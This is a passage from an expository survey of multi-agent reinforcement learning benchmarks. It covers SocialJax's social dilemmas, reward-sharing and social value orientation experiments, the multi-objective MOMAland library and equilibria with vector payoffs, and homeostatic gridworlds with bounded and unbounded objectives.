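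An agent that recognises its teammates can cooperate with them and exploit everyone else. The contest's organisers define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the focal players' returns. Counting the bots' returns as well would have made exploitation less attractive. In the appendix, the organisers report both and acknowledge that more than one measure is needed.

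Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to work out which abilities the entries had. The organisers had labelled each scenario according to whether it called for abilities such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and estimated an entry's expected score in a scenario as

$$\prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho + \delta_j\,\theta_j\right]$$

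Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario requires ability $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\theta_j$ is the entry's level of that ability, and $\rho$ is its base chance, the level it reaches when an ability is not needed. With a base chance of 0.95, an entry has an expected score of about 0.70 in a scenario that requires none of the seven abilities. If the scenario requires only reciprocity and the entry's level is 0.5, the expected score falls to about 0.37.

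The entries with higher scores had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that some leading teams may have gained their advantage where cooperation was not needed. The labels limit this evidence because some abilities were needed in only a few scenarios, others always appeared together, and the researchers dropped the labels that were associated with higher scores. The hard-coded entry's rules are more direct evidence that a team could score well without making its agents generally cooperative.

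A 2024 contest applied the same idea to agents based on language models. Participants had to build their agents without knowing which situations or other players the agents would face (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025).

### A faster suite

Training for a billion steps takes so much computing on CPUs that few groups could repeat the Melting Pot experiments. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine social dilemmas to run on graphics processors. On a machine with one graphics processor and 14 CPU cores, training was at least 50 times as fast as with Melting Pot's baselines in RLlib, a widely used training library. A billion steps of Coins took less than three hours, compared with about 150 hours in RLlib.

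SocialJax's speed gain comes from running many games at once. A single game of Clean Up runs at about 1,100 steps per second in SocialJax, slower than the original's 2,700, but 4,096 simultaneous games reach a combined speed of about 610,000 steps per second.

SocialJax agents see a grid of numbers instead of an image. This probably loses little, since the organisers of the 2023 contest found no significant difference when they shrank each map square from 64 pixels to one.

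The table lists the games, with the three versions of Commons Harvest in one row. The last column shows the motive to defect that Guo and colleagues found in each.

| Game | Selfish choice | Choice that helps the group | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Take every coin | Leave the other player's coins | Fear |
| Commons Harvest | Eat the last apple in a patch | Leave it | Fear |
| Gift Refinement | Keep tokens | Give them away, which triples them | Fear |
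| Mushrooms | Eat red mushrooms | Eat blue ones | Fear |
| Clean Up | Pick apples | Clean the river | Greed |
| Coop Mining | Mine iron alone | Mine gold together | Mainly greed |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collect "defect" tokens | Collect "cooperate" tokens | Mainly greed |

In Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives one point to the player that eats it. A green one gives two points, divided among all players, and a blue one gives three, divided among everyone except the eater. An orange one takes 0.2 points from every player. Players can't move while they digest, which takes 10 steps for red, 15 for green and 20 for blue. A blue mushroom thus gives the group more than a red one, but the eater gets nothing and has to stand still for twice as long.

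The choice also affects what grows next. Eating a blue mushroom can make red, green and blue ones grow back, but eating a red one can bring back only red. So if players eat only red mushrooms, the kinds that benefit the group never grow back.

In Coop Mining, a player can mine iron alone for one point. Each player who mines gold gets eight points, but only if two to four players mine the same deposit within three steps. New iron appears two and a half times as often as new gold.

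### Where fear and greed came from

Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams to find the motives in the table. Their cooperators were agents trained with a common reward, the total for the whole group, and their defectors were agents trained with individual rewards. They mixed the two in different proportions and averaged their returns over 30 episodes.

In *Commons Harvest: Open*, a single defector severely reduced everyone else's return by eating the last apples in the patches. With one apple nearby, an apple takes 1,000 steps on average to regrow at an empty site, compared with 100 in the 2017 game. In the Closed version, severe damage required more than one defector, since a defector that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, and a defector did well once enough others were cleaning.

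Some of these results do not match the classic games that SocialJax lists for its environments. SocialJax lists Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt, a game with fear but no greed, yet its diagram shows mainly greed. Agents trained with a common reward tended to neglect the iron, which left more of it for a defector. SocialJax lists Mushrooms as a game of Chicken, which has greed but no fear, yet it found fear.

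The absence of greed in Commons Harvest needs to be interpreted with particular caution. A lone defector did worse there than it would have by cooperating, but it had trained among other selfish agents on a map that soon ran out of apples, so it had no chance to learn how to exploit agents that held back. An agent trained among cooperators, as Melting Pot trains exploiters against bots, might learn to take more than its share without ruining the patches, in which case the diagram would show greed as well.

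### Preferences as angles

Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of making agents care about others. In the first, called social value orientation, an agent aims for a certain balance between its own reward and other agents' rewards. If $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others, the balance is the angle

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

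The angle is 0° if only the agent itself earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. The agent has a target angle $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ and maximises

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\right|$$

where $w$ is the weight of the preference. Suppose an agent earns 4 points while the others average 1. The angle is about 14°. If the target is 45° and $w$ is 0.05 per degree, the agent loses about 1.55 points and is left with a utility of 2.45.

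| Target angle | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up return | 0.02 | 0.06 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Harvest: Open return | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Mushrooms return | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |

Returns in these games were highest at the largest angles, but they didn't rise with every increase in angle. In *Harvest: Open*, agents that aimed for equal rewards did slightly worse than those with a target of 0°. The researchers also chose the weight $w$ that worked best at 90° and used it for every angle, which may have put the other angles at a disadvantage.

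An agent with a target of 0° loses utility whenever others earn a reward, even though this target is supposed to represent an individualist. The agent therefore has a reason to keep others from earning anything. This may explain why such agents earned only 6 points in Mushrooms, while agents trained on their own rewards alone earned 232.

At the other extreme, an agent with a target of 90° may avoid eating so that others can. SocialJax measures cooperation in Commons Harvest by the number of apples left on the map, which is a weak measure because a group that never ate would score very high. In the Open version, agents with a 90° target left about 38 apples, compared with about 24 for agents trained with a common reward. But their return was only 255, while common-reward agents reached 420 in the reward-exchange experiment.

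Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the measure works well as long as agents earn rewards for collecting apples. The measure separates selfish agents, which left about one apple, from the rest. But ranking cooperative groups also requires the return, because a large stock may result from careful harvesting or from agents collecting fewer apples than they could have without depleting the stock.

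### Sharing rewards and assigning credit

The second method, reward exchange, has each agent keep a share $s$ of its reward and divide the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents. Agent $i$ then learns from

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Reward exchange redistributes points without changing the group's total. Each setting has a ratio, which is the value to an agent of a point earned by another agent divided by the value of a point it earns itself. A ratio of 0 means individual rewards, and a ratio of 1 means a common reward. With seven agents and a ratio of 0.5, each agent keeps a quarter of its own reward and receives an eighth of each other agent's.

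| Ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, selfish agents earned a return of zero, and agents given a common reward earned 970. But agents that valued their own apples twice as much as other agents' apples earned 1,780.

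Guo and colleagues suggest that the reason is credit assignment, the difficulty of telling whose action earned a reward. Like the agents trained on the plain sum of payoffs, an agent that shares in everyone's reward may learn to do nothing. Melting Pot's developers gave the same explanation for some of their prosocial agents' poor results, and called it the lazy agent problem.

The weights in the formula make this explanation plausible. If the seven agents share everything equally, each apple adds 0.143 to an agent's utility, whoever eats it. At a ratio of 0.5, an apple the agent eats adds 0.25, and an apple another agent eats adds 0.125. The agent therefore gets a clearer signal about its own picking, while the reward for growing apples for others hardly falls.

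In *Harvest: Open*, the return kept rising as agents shared more of their rewards, and it was highest with a fully common reward. Agents easily learn to pick apples but find it hard to stop, and a stronger signal for their own picking doesn't help them stop. The final increase, from 393 to 420, is small compared with the variation between runs, so a fully common reward may not be necessary. In Gift Refinement, where an agent must give tokens away and trust others to do the same, anything less than a common reward greatly reduced the return.

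The experiment doesn't isolate credit assignment as the cause in Clean Up, and results varied widely between runs at the same ratio (the standard deviation was 340 at the best ratio). A more direct test would vary the number of agents. If credit assignment is the problem, the disadvantage of a common reward should grow with the number of agents, because each agent's actions account for a smaller part of its reward.

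### Testing with familiar partners

The SocialJax returns come from agents playing with the partners they trained with, so they don't measure how well agents do with unfamiliar partners, which Melting Pot was built to test. A return of 420 in *Harvest: Open* means that a group can learn restraint when all its members share their rewards. There is reason to doubt that this restraint would last if unfamiliar agents joined, because in SocialJax's Schelling diagram, a single defector was enough to ruin the harvest for agents trained with a common reward.

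The diagrams combine agents from separate training runs, which is close to a Melting Pot scenario, but Guo and colleagues used them to classify the games, not to score the training methods. They could put agents from each reward ratio through the same test, with one defector, then two, and so on. Agents trained at a ratio of 0.5 might be harder to exploit than those trained with a common reward, even in games where they earn less among themselves.

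SocialJax's speed makes such tests practical, because researchers can train many background populations in the time that one used to take. They can't use Melting Pot's bots directly, because those bots take images as input and SocialJax provides grids of numbers. Researchers would therefore have to decide again what the unfamiliar agents should be like.

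## MOMAland: scoring several objectives separately

In SocialJax and Melting Pot, each agent gets a single reward at every step, however many kinds of item the game contains. MOMAland, a library of games for several agents, gives each agent a list of rewards, one per objective. In *MOMALAND*, Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) present it as the first standard collection of games with several agents and several objectives. They argue that researchers usually simplify such problems by fixing the trade-off between objectives beforehand or by letting one program make all the decisions.

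### Vector rewards and utility functions

With $d$ objectives, an agent's reward at each step is a vector of $d$ numbers. Its expected long-term payoff is defined as in an ordinary Markov game, but separately for each objective.

Suppose one agent ends the day with 10 units of food and 3 of water, and another with 6 of each. The vectors (10, 3) and (6, 6) don't show which agent did better, so a utility function $u$ turns each vector into one number. The first agent scores higher if $u$ adds the two amounts (13 to 12), but the second scores higher if $u$ takes the smaller amount (6 to 3).

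Agents can share a reward vector and still have different utility functions. If two agents both receive (10, 3) for food and water, but one cares mostly about food and the other about water, they will disagree about what to do next. A shared reward therefore guarantees a common interest only if the agents value it in the same way.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on food and $1-w$ on water. Suppose an agent can choose among three plans for the day, which yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) units of food and water. An agent that needs both should choose the third plan, but no weighted sum ranks it first. It scores 4 whatever the weights, while one of the other plans always scores at least 5 because one of the weights is at least 0.5.

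Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give almost the same example with two people in place of food and water. With equal weights, giving one person 10 and the other nothing scores higher than giving both 4. Fan, Peng and colleagues favour the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the proportional fairness objective that Xu and colleagues used in Clean Up. Both the geometric mean and the minimum give the balanced plan a utility of 4 and the other two 0. One of MOMAland's games is based on the board game Ingenious, which uses the minimum to decide the winner, the player whose lowest score in any colour is highest.

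An algorithm can discard some plans before anyone knows the utility function. One vector Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, (4, 4) dominates (3, 4), but neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) dominates (4, 4). The Pareto front is the set of vectors that no other available vector dominates. A user can choose a trade-off from the front after training. Comparing plans this way works only if more of each objective is always better, which is not true of a homeostatic objective such as keeping body temperature within a range.

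### Two ways to average

Suppose an agent alternates between the two one-sided plans, getting (10, 0) on one day and (0, 10) on the next. Each day is a separate episode, and its utility is min(food, water). If $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of totals for one episode, there are two ways to rate this behaviour:

$$u\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\right) = \min(5, 5) = 5 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[u(\mathbf{G})\right] = \frac{0 + 0}{2} = 0$$

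The first is the utility of the average outcome, called scalarised expected returns. The second is the average utility of the outcomes, called expected scalarised returns. The two are always equal when the utility is a weighted sum. Felten and colleagues explain that the first suits a user who cares about results over many runs, and the second a user who cares about each run. For example, a good average may be enough for someone who can store both goods in a warehouse, but not for an animal that cannot survive a day without water.

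The order also decides whether alternating is better than the steady (4, 4). Alternating scores 5 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while the steady policy scores 4 on both. Fan and colleagues use a similar lottery to argue for the second measure, because a policy can score as fair on the first even if it is unfair in every episode. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of example against the second measure, because it can favor a plan even when another plan has a better average outcome on every objective. Which objection matters more depends on whether a surplus from one episode can make up for a shortage in another.

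The length of an episode also affects the score. If the food day and the water day belong to one episode, the total is (10, 10) and both measures give 10. In their version of the second measure, Lin and colleagues instead apply the utility function at every step, so an agent that eats on one step and drinks on the next would score 0 throughout.

Averaging utilities also makes learning harder. Fan and colleagues describe a program that buys dessert for a household whose members like different things. To be fair, it needs a record of who got their favourite last week, so a policy based only on the current state isn't enough. Their algorithm keeps a running total of what each person has received. They also prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy when utility is the geometric mean. The problem is tractable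 if the geometric mean is applied to the average outcome instead.

### The interface and the baselines

MOMAland belongs to the Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation that maintains widely used software for reinforcement learning. It extends PettingZoo, the foundation's library for reinforcement learning with several agents, and keeps its two interfaces. In the parallel interface all agents act at once, and in the other they take turns, as in a board game. In both, a program sends actions to the game and gets back observations and rewards, but each reward in MOMAland is an array of numbers, one for each objective.

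Small add-on programs called wrappers convert the games for use with older algorithms. One replaces each agent's vector with a weighted sum of its entries, which produces an ordinary game for several agents. Another merges all agents into a single one that sees everything and receives the sum or average of their vectors. The resulting problem has several objectives but no conflict between agents.

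MOMAPPO, the main baseline for teams, picks a set of weights, trains the whole team on the weighted sum of the objectives, and measures the team's score on each one. It repeats this with many sets of weights and keeps the policies that no other policy dominates. Felten and colleagues tested it on a game in which walking robots carry a package and score separately for moving it forward and keeping it steady. In the best run, 20 sets of weights produced four undominated policies. Felten and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true Pareto front for most of the games, so it is hard to tell how many good trade-offs an algorithm has missed.

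The baselines assume either that the agents form a team or that each agent's utility is a known weighted sum. None of them handles individual rewards together with a non-linear utility function, as in a group of selfish agents that each need both food and water.

### Item gathering

In MO-ItemGathering, agents move around a grid with items of several colours, and each colour is a separate objective. An agent that steps on a red item gets one point on the red objective and nothing on the others. Every agent sees the positions of all items and agents, and can move in four directions or stay put. Users choose the size of the grid, the number of agents and colours, and whether each agent scores only for the items it collects or for everything the group collects.

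The game comes from earlier work with one learning agent and one scripted agent that always went for the nearest red item. MOMAland lets all the agents learn.

The agents' utility functions determine what kind of game they play. Suppose two agents share a map with two red and two green items. If one wants only red and the other only green, they have no conflict. If both want only red, one agent's gain is the other's loss. If each wants as many red-and-green pairs as possible, they do best if each takes one red and one green. An agent that takes both red items and one green still has only one pair, but leaves the other agent with none.

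None of these cases is a commons dilemma like the Commons Game, because leaving an item in place does not make other items grow. An agent that holds back can leave more for others, but it can't increase the total.

Felten and colleagues tested the game with two agents and three colours on an 8-by-8 grid, using the wrapper that merges the agents into one. They compared an algorithm that assumes the objectives are combined in a weighted sum with one that searches for the whole Pareto front. The two performed about equally well, though the second found one more trade-off on average. Because one program controlled both agents, the experiment did not test how selfish gatherers would behave.

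Lin and colleagues later trained agents on individual rewards in this game, using an algorithm that gives a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The algorithm's average utility was 1.82, compared with 1.65 for MOMAPPO, but the difference was smaller than the reported variation. They also measured success by the total for all agents, which can rise even if one agent gets nothing.

### The beach problem

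In MO-BPD, the Multi-Objective Beach Problem Domain, each agent is a tourist who chooses a section of a beach. Tourists can stay where they are or move to a neighbouring section. They belong to one of two types, A and B, and each section has a capacity $\psi$. If $x$ tourists end up on a section, its two scores are:

$$\text{capacity} = x\,e^{-x/\psi} \qquad\qquad \text{mixture} = \frac{\min(A, B)}{A + B}$$

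Here $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of tourists of each type. The capacity score is highest when exactly $\psi$ tourists are present, and the mixture score is highest when the types are equally common. With a capacity of 3, the formulas give:

| Tourists on the section | Capacity score | Mixture score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 A, 1 B | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 2 A, 1 B | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 2 A, 2 B | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 A, 3 B | 0.36 | 0.30 |

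The ideal number of tourists is odd, so a group of that size can't have equal numbers of both types. Of the four groups in the table, only the second and third are on the Pareto front. A tourist would prefer the group of three to the group of four only if capacity had a weight above about 77%.

The larger conflict comes from crowding. In one experiment, 50 tourists (35 A and 15 B) shared five sections with a capacity of 3 each, enough room for only 15. Felten and colleagues trained each tourist separately, with equal weights on the two objectives. In some runs, each tourist received the scores of its own section, and in others, everyone received the sum over all sections. The groups trained on the shared reward did better, as in the original 2018 study. But the tourists scored higher early in training, when they still chose largely at random, than later, and they failed to keep the good arrangements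 they had found by chance.

The experiment measured success by adding up the sections' scores, without weighting them by the number of tourists on each. If ten tourists go to each of the five sections, the capacity scores add up to 1.78. If three go to each of four sections and the remaining 38 go to the fifth, they add up to 4.41. Yet the average tourist's capacity score falls from 0.36 to 0.26, because most tourists are on the crowded section. A tourist who leaves it for an emptier section lowers the team's score but is much better off.

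This is a conflict between the individual and the team score, but it isn't a social dilemma in the usual sense, because most tourists gain when everyone acts selfishly. A weaker conflict remains because the average capacity score would be 0.39, slightly better than an even split, with six tourists on each of four sections and 26 on the fifth. The tourists would have to agree on who joins the 26, or take turns over several days.

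### Which games are social dilemmas?

The clearest social dilemma in MOMAland is a traffic game, MO-RouteChoice. Drivers choose a route through a road network, and their two objectives are to save time and money. One of the networks illustrates Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey longer. In the test, 4,200 drivers could take either of two ordinary routes or a third that used a connecting road between them. When every driver cared only about time, they all learned to use the connecting road, and the average journey took 18 units of time. If they had ignored it and split equally between the other two routes, the average would have been 15. Felten and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons.

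The second objective, the money cost, can resolve this dilemma. It is a toll based on the extra delay each driver causes others. When drivers gave the toll at least half the weight, their average journey time fell to 15, and even a weight of 10% reduced the delay. As with inequity aversion in Clean Up, changing what the agents want removes much of the temptation. But travel time still has its own score, so researchers can check whether the toll shortened the journeys.

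Most of the other games are team problems or contests:

| Game | Separate objectives | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Route choice | Time, money | Social dilemma on the Braess network |
| Beach problem | Crowding, mixture of types | Congestion with individual rewards, or a team problem |
| Item gathering | Each colour of item | Competition for items, or a team problem |
| Gem mining | Each type of gem | Team problem |
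| Walking robots | Progress, steadiness | Team problem |
| Three drone games | Closeness to a target, distance from other drones | Team problems |
| Piston ball | Moving the ball, being under it, saving time | Individual rewards, but a common task |
| Breakthrough, Connect 4 | Winning, speed and others | Two-player contests |
| Ingenious, SameGame | Points in each colour | Individual or team rewards |

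MOMAland has no direct equivalent of the Commons Game for studying selfish agents and a resource they can exhaust.

### Equilibria with vector payoffs

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but "gains" is ambiguous if the payoff is a vector. Lin and colleagues use the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can improve one of its objectives by changing strategy alone without worsening another of its objectives. They prove that every finite game of the kind they study has at least one such equilibrium, and that these equilibria are exactly the ordinary Nash equilibria that appear when each player scores outcomes by some weighted sum of its objectives, with all weights above zero.

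This is consistent with the earlier example, in which no weighted sum could select (4, 4), because Lin and colleagues let players randomise and judge them by average outcomes. A player can then mix (10, 0) and (0, 10) to get (5, 5) on average, which dominates (4, 4). With equal weights, the mixture ties with the two one-sided plans for the highest weighted sum. A weighted sum can therefore support a balanced equilibrium without giving the player any reason to choose it over an unbalanced one.

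In a social dilemma, the Pareto-Nash condition may rule out very little. In an invented example, two boats can each fish heavily or spare the stock. Their catches follow the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the fish left in the lake are a second objective.

| This boat | Other boat | This boat's catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares | Spares | 3 | 4 |
| Fishes | Spares | 4 | 2 |
| Spares | Fishes | 0 | 2 |
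| Fishes | Fishes | 1 | 0 |

A boat that starts fishing heavily gains one unit of catch and loses two units of fish left in the lake, whatever the other boat does. Neither choice dominates the other, so all four outcomes are Pareto-Nash equilibria. If both boats give the catch a weight above two-thirds, both fish heavily. With a lower weight, both spare the stock. At a catch weight of 0.8, the combined scores still form a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each boat gets 3.2 if both spare the stock and 0.8 if both fish heavily.

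The alternative is to give each player a utility function and look for a Nash equilibrium in utilities. If players maximise the average utility of outcomes, we can replace each vector in the payoff table with its utility, and a finite game of this kind always has an equilibrium. An equilibrium may not exist if players instead maximise the utility of the average outcome. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues discuss this problem in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2020), and Röpke and colleagues studied when equilibria exist in *On Nash equilibria in normal-form games with vectorial payoffs* (2022).

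In an example Lin and colleagues adapt from Röpke and colleagues, two players each choose A or B. Both have the utility function $u(v_1, v_2) = v_1^2 + v_2^2$, which favours a large amount of one objective over moderate amounts of both.

| Choices (first, second player) | First player's vector | Second player's vector | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1, 0) | (½, 0) | 1, ¼ |
| A, B | (½, 0) | (0, 1) | ¼, 1 |
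| B, B | (0, 1) | (0, ½) | 1, ¼ |
| B, A | (0, ½) | (1, 0) | ¼, 1 |

In each row, the player with a utility of ¼ can get 1 by switching. This leads to the next row, or from the last row back to the first, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In an ordinary game, players can escape such a cycle by randomising. Suppose the second player tosses a fair coin. The first player's average vector is then (¾, 0) from A and (0, ¾) from B, and either gives a utility of 0.56. If the first player also tosses a coin, its average vector is (⅜, ⅜), which gives a utility of only 0.28. The first player therefore does better with a fixed choice, and the cycle starts again.

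If the same players instead maximise their average utility, both can choose between A and B by tossing a coin. Each action then gives 0.625, so neither player has a reason to switch. The problem comes from a utility function that lowers the value of mixing. Röpke and colleagues show that equilibria are guaranteed under the first measure if the utility functions are continuous and never assign a mixture a lower value than the worse of its parts. The minimum of food and water meets both conditions, so agents with balanced needs do not face this problem.

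### MO-Resource Race and MO-Negotiation

Lin and colleagues also built four small games with two agents and two objectives, two of which concern sharing resources. In MO-Resource Race, agents collect from red and blue sources on a 12-by-12 grid. One red source lies near the start, and three blue ones lie in the far corner, at least 20 moves away. Each episode lasts 40 steps. An agent that harvests a source gets two points on that colour's objective, and the other agent loses 0.3 on the same objective. If both harvest the source together, each gets one point. The source is ready again two steps later, so the agents can't exhaust it. The agents specialise in different colours or compete for the same one, depending on the weights they give the two objectives.

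In MO-Resource Race, harvesting hurts the rival a little but produces far more than it destroys, so the group gains nothing by holding back. The game is therefore a contest with some room for specialisation rather than a commons dilemma.

MO-Negotiation comes closer to a dilemma. In each of 30 rounds, both agents demand a low, medium or high share. The two objectives are material gain and the quality of cooperation. If both demand high, each gets 0.9 material points and −1 for cooperation. Otherwise, a low, medium or high demand brings one, two or three material points, and both agents get up to two points for cooperation, less if their demands differ. An agent that demands low 12 times in a row earns a reputation. As long as it keeps demanding low, both agents get 2.5 material points and 4 for cooperation each round.

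The rules imply these totals for three ways of playing:

| Play | Material gain | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both always demand medium | 60 each | 60 each |
| One builds a reputation while the other demands high | Builder 57, other 81 | 84 each |
| Both build a reputation | 57 each | 96 each |

An agent that cares only about material gain does better in the first row than as a builder. With equal weights, building alone is worth 70.5, compared with 60 if both agents always demand medium. But letting the other agent build is worth 82.5, more than the 76.5 from building together. As in Chicken, each agent would rather build than have nobody build, but would prefer that the other do it.

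The researchers wanted agents that could play well under many different weights. Their method spends the first 2,000 of 8,000 training episodes exploring unfamiliar situations, ignoring reward, and then learns how to act under a range of weights. They compared it with four alternatives and tested each on 60 random combinations of weights. The "gain from switching" in the table is the largest gain the researchers' search found for either agent from changing its policy alone. A smaller gain means the agents are closer to an equilibrium.

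| Game and method | Gain from switching | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Race, exploration first | 3.1 | 19.0 |
| Resource Race, four alternatives | 15.5 to 18.9 | 9.0 to 13.2 |
| Negotiation, exploration first | 5.8 | 77.9 |
| Negotiation, four alternatives | 18.5 to 20.6 | 59.8 to 61.9 |

In a control experiment, the researchers moved the blue sources close to the start and let agents earn a reputation after two rounds instead of twelve. The new method then no longer had a clear advantage. In Negotiation, all five methods reached an average utility of about 94. Many agents in the original game had failed to cooperate because they had never discovered what a reputation could do. This is again the problem of unwilling and unable agents, and scoring two objectives separately did not solve it.

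### Public goods and donated apples

Two other studies add objectives to familiar social dilemmas. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan and colleagues, 2024) treats a player's individual and collective rewards as separate objectives. A non-linear utility function represents each player's attitude to risk, and players may be uncertain how closely their own interests match the group's. Some combinations of preferences and uncertainty led agents to cooperate when defecting was the dominant strategy, and others led them to defect when cooperating was dominant.

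An invented example without uncertainty shows how a curved utility function can do this. Four players have one coin each and can keep it or put it in a pot. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributed coin returns half a coin to each player. If a player's utility is the number of coins it keeps plus its share of the pot, keeping the coin is always better. Now suppose the utility function squares the share before adding it.

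| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility from contributing | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Utility from keeping the coin | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.25 |

Contributing is now better once two others do it, so the game has become a Stag Hunt. A utility function that flattens out can instead make keeping the coin better. If the pot grows sixfold, a contributed coin returns 1.5 coins to its owner, so contributing always gives the higher plain sum. But if the sum uses the square root of the share, a player whose three partners contribute gets a utility of 2.45 by joining them and 3.12 by keeping its coin.

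Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, start from Gathering. In their ethical gathering game, some agents are better at collecting apples than others. Agents with more than they need can put apples in a donation box, and agents in need can take them out. Each agent has an individual objective, collecting apples, and an ethical objective that represents beneficence. The researchers look for a weight on the ethical objective large enough to make ethical behaviour the best choice for each agent. They then train the agents on the weighted sum of the two objectives, and the agents learn to make up for their unequal abilities.

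Their method uses two objectives to design the game and a single reward to train the agents. It also depends on someone deciding what counts as ethical and scoring it correctly. A large weight on that score would make a mistake in it affect the agents' behavior more.

### Would a better single reward be enough?

Designers could avoid much of this complexity by choosing a better single reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued far more generally that maximising reward is sufficient to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They accept that reward can drive intelligent behaviour but dispute that a single number is always adequate, and defend models with several explicit objectives. They also argue that relying on a single number creates an unacceptable risk of unsafe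 or unethical behaviour in very capable systems.

The objection is right about the food-and-water agent in one important case, when designers know the utility function and care about the result of every episode. They can then give the agent min(food, water) as its only reward at the end of the day. This reward expresses the preference exactly, although the agent may learn slowly from a reward that comes so late, and it has to keep track of what it has already collected.

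The same solution fails if the designers care about the average over many days. The utility of the average outcome is 5 for alternating daily between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and 0 for repeating either one. Suppose the designers give a reward of $a$ for a day with (10, 0) and $b$ for a day with (0, 10). An agent that alternates gets $(a+b)/2$ on average, which can never exceed the larger of $a$ and $b$, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ can make alternating strictly better than repeating either plan.

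A single reward also requires the designers to settle the trade-off before training. With separate scores, the method of Lin and colleagues can gather information about a game once and reuse it for many different weights. Someone still has to choose the objectives, though, and a vector reward does not show harms that those objectives don't measure.

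## Gridworlds with food, water and money: bounded and unbounded objectives

In the food-and-water examples so far, we assumed that more of each is always better, but real needs have an upper limit. Someone who is full after one dinner gains nothing from a third. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents nine small gridworlds that include this limit. In some, an agent has to keep its food and water within a healthy range, which is a homeostatic objective. In others it can also collect gold and silver without limit, and in one it shares its food with a second agent.

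The November 2025 version of the working paper builds on AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test worlds DeepMind released in 2017. Pihlakas added support for several agents, a separate score for each objective, and maps that change between episodes.

### Nine environments in three stages

The first stage tests one kind of goal or danger at a time, the second combines several objectives, and the third adds another agent. A plus sign marks scores that add points, and a minus sign marks penalties.

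| Stage | Environment | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food Unbounded | Food (+) |
| 1 | Danger Tiles | Food (+), injury (−) |
| 1 | Predators | Food (+), injury (−) |
| 1 | Food Homeostasis | Food (+), too little food (−), too much food (−) |
| 1 | Food Sustainability | Food (+) |
| 2 | Food-Drink Homeostasis | The three food scores, and the same three for drink |
| 2 | Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold | The same six, gold (+) |
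| 2 | Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold-Silver | The same six, gold (+), silver (+) |
| 3 | Food Sharing | Food (+), too little food (−), movement (−), cooperation (+) |

Food Unbounded is a warm-up that tests only whether an agent can find and eat food. The predators move at random, but a predator that steps on an agent stays there until the agent moves away. In the homeostatic environments, the agent's observations include its own food and water levels, so it can tell whether it is hungry or full.

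Pihlakas regards the first two stages as preparation for cooperation. An agent that keeps eating after it is full is unlikely to leave anything for others.

### Enough food and ever more gold

Two illustrative formulas, which do not come from the benchmark's code, show the difference between a bounded and an unbounded objective. If $x$ is the agent's food level and the healthy range runs from $L$ to $U$, a homeostatic score could be

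$$h(x) = -\max(0,\, L-x) - \max(0,\, x-U)$$

With a range from 8 to 12, an agent loses three points at a level of 5 or 15 and none at 10. The best possible score is 0, so an agent with that score can't gain anything by eating.

For $g$ gold coins, a score with diminishing returns could be

$$d(g) = \ln(1+g)$$

The first coin adds 0.69 points, the tenth about 0.10 and the hundredth about 0.01. Each coin adds fewer points than the one before, but the total has no upper limit. Pihlakas suggests that homeostasis suits final biological goals and that diminishing returns suit things that are useful for other purposes, such as money. He calls food and drink safety objectives and gold and silver performance objectives. The software makes diminishing returns for gold and silver optional.

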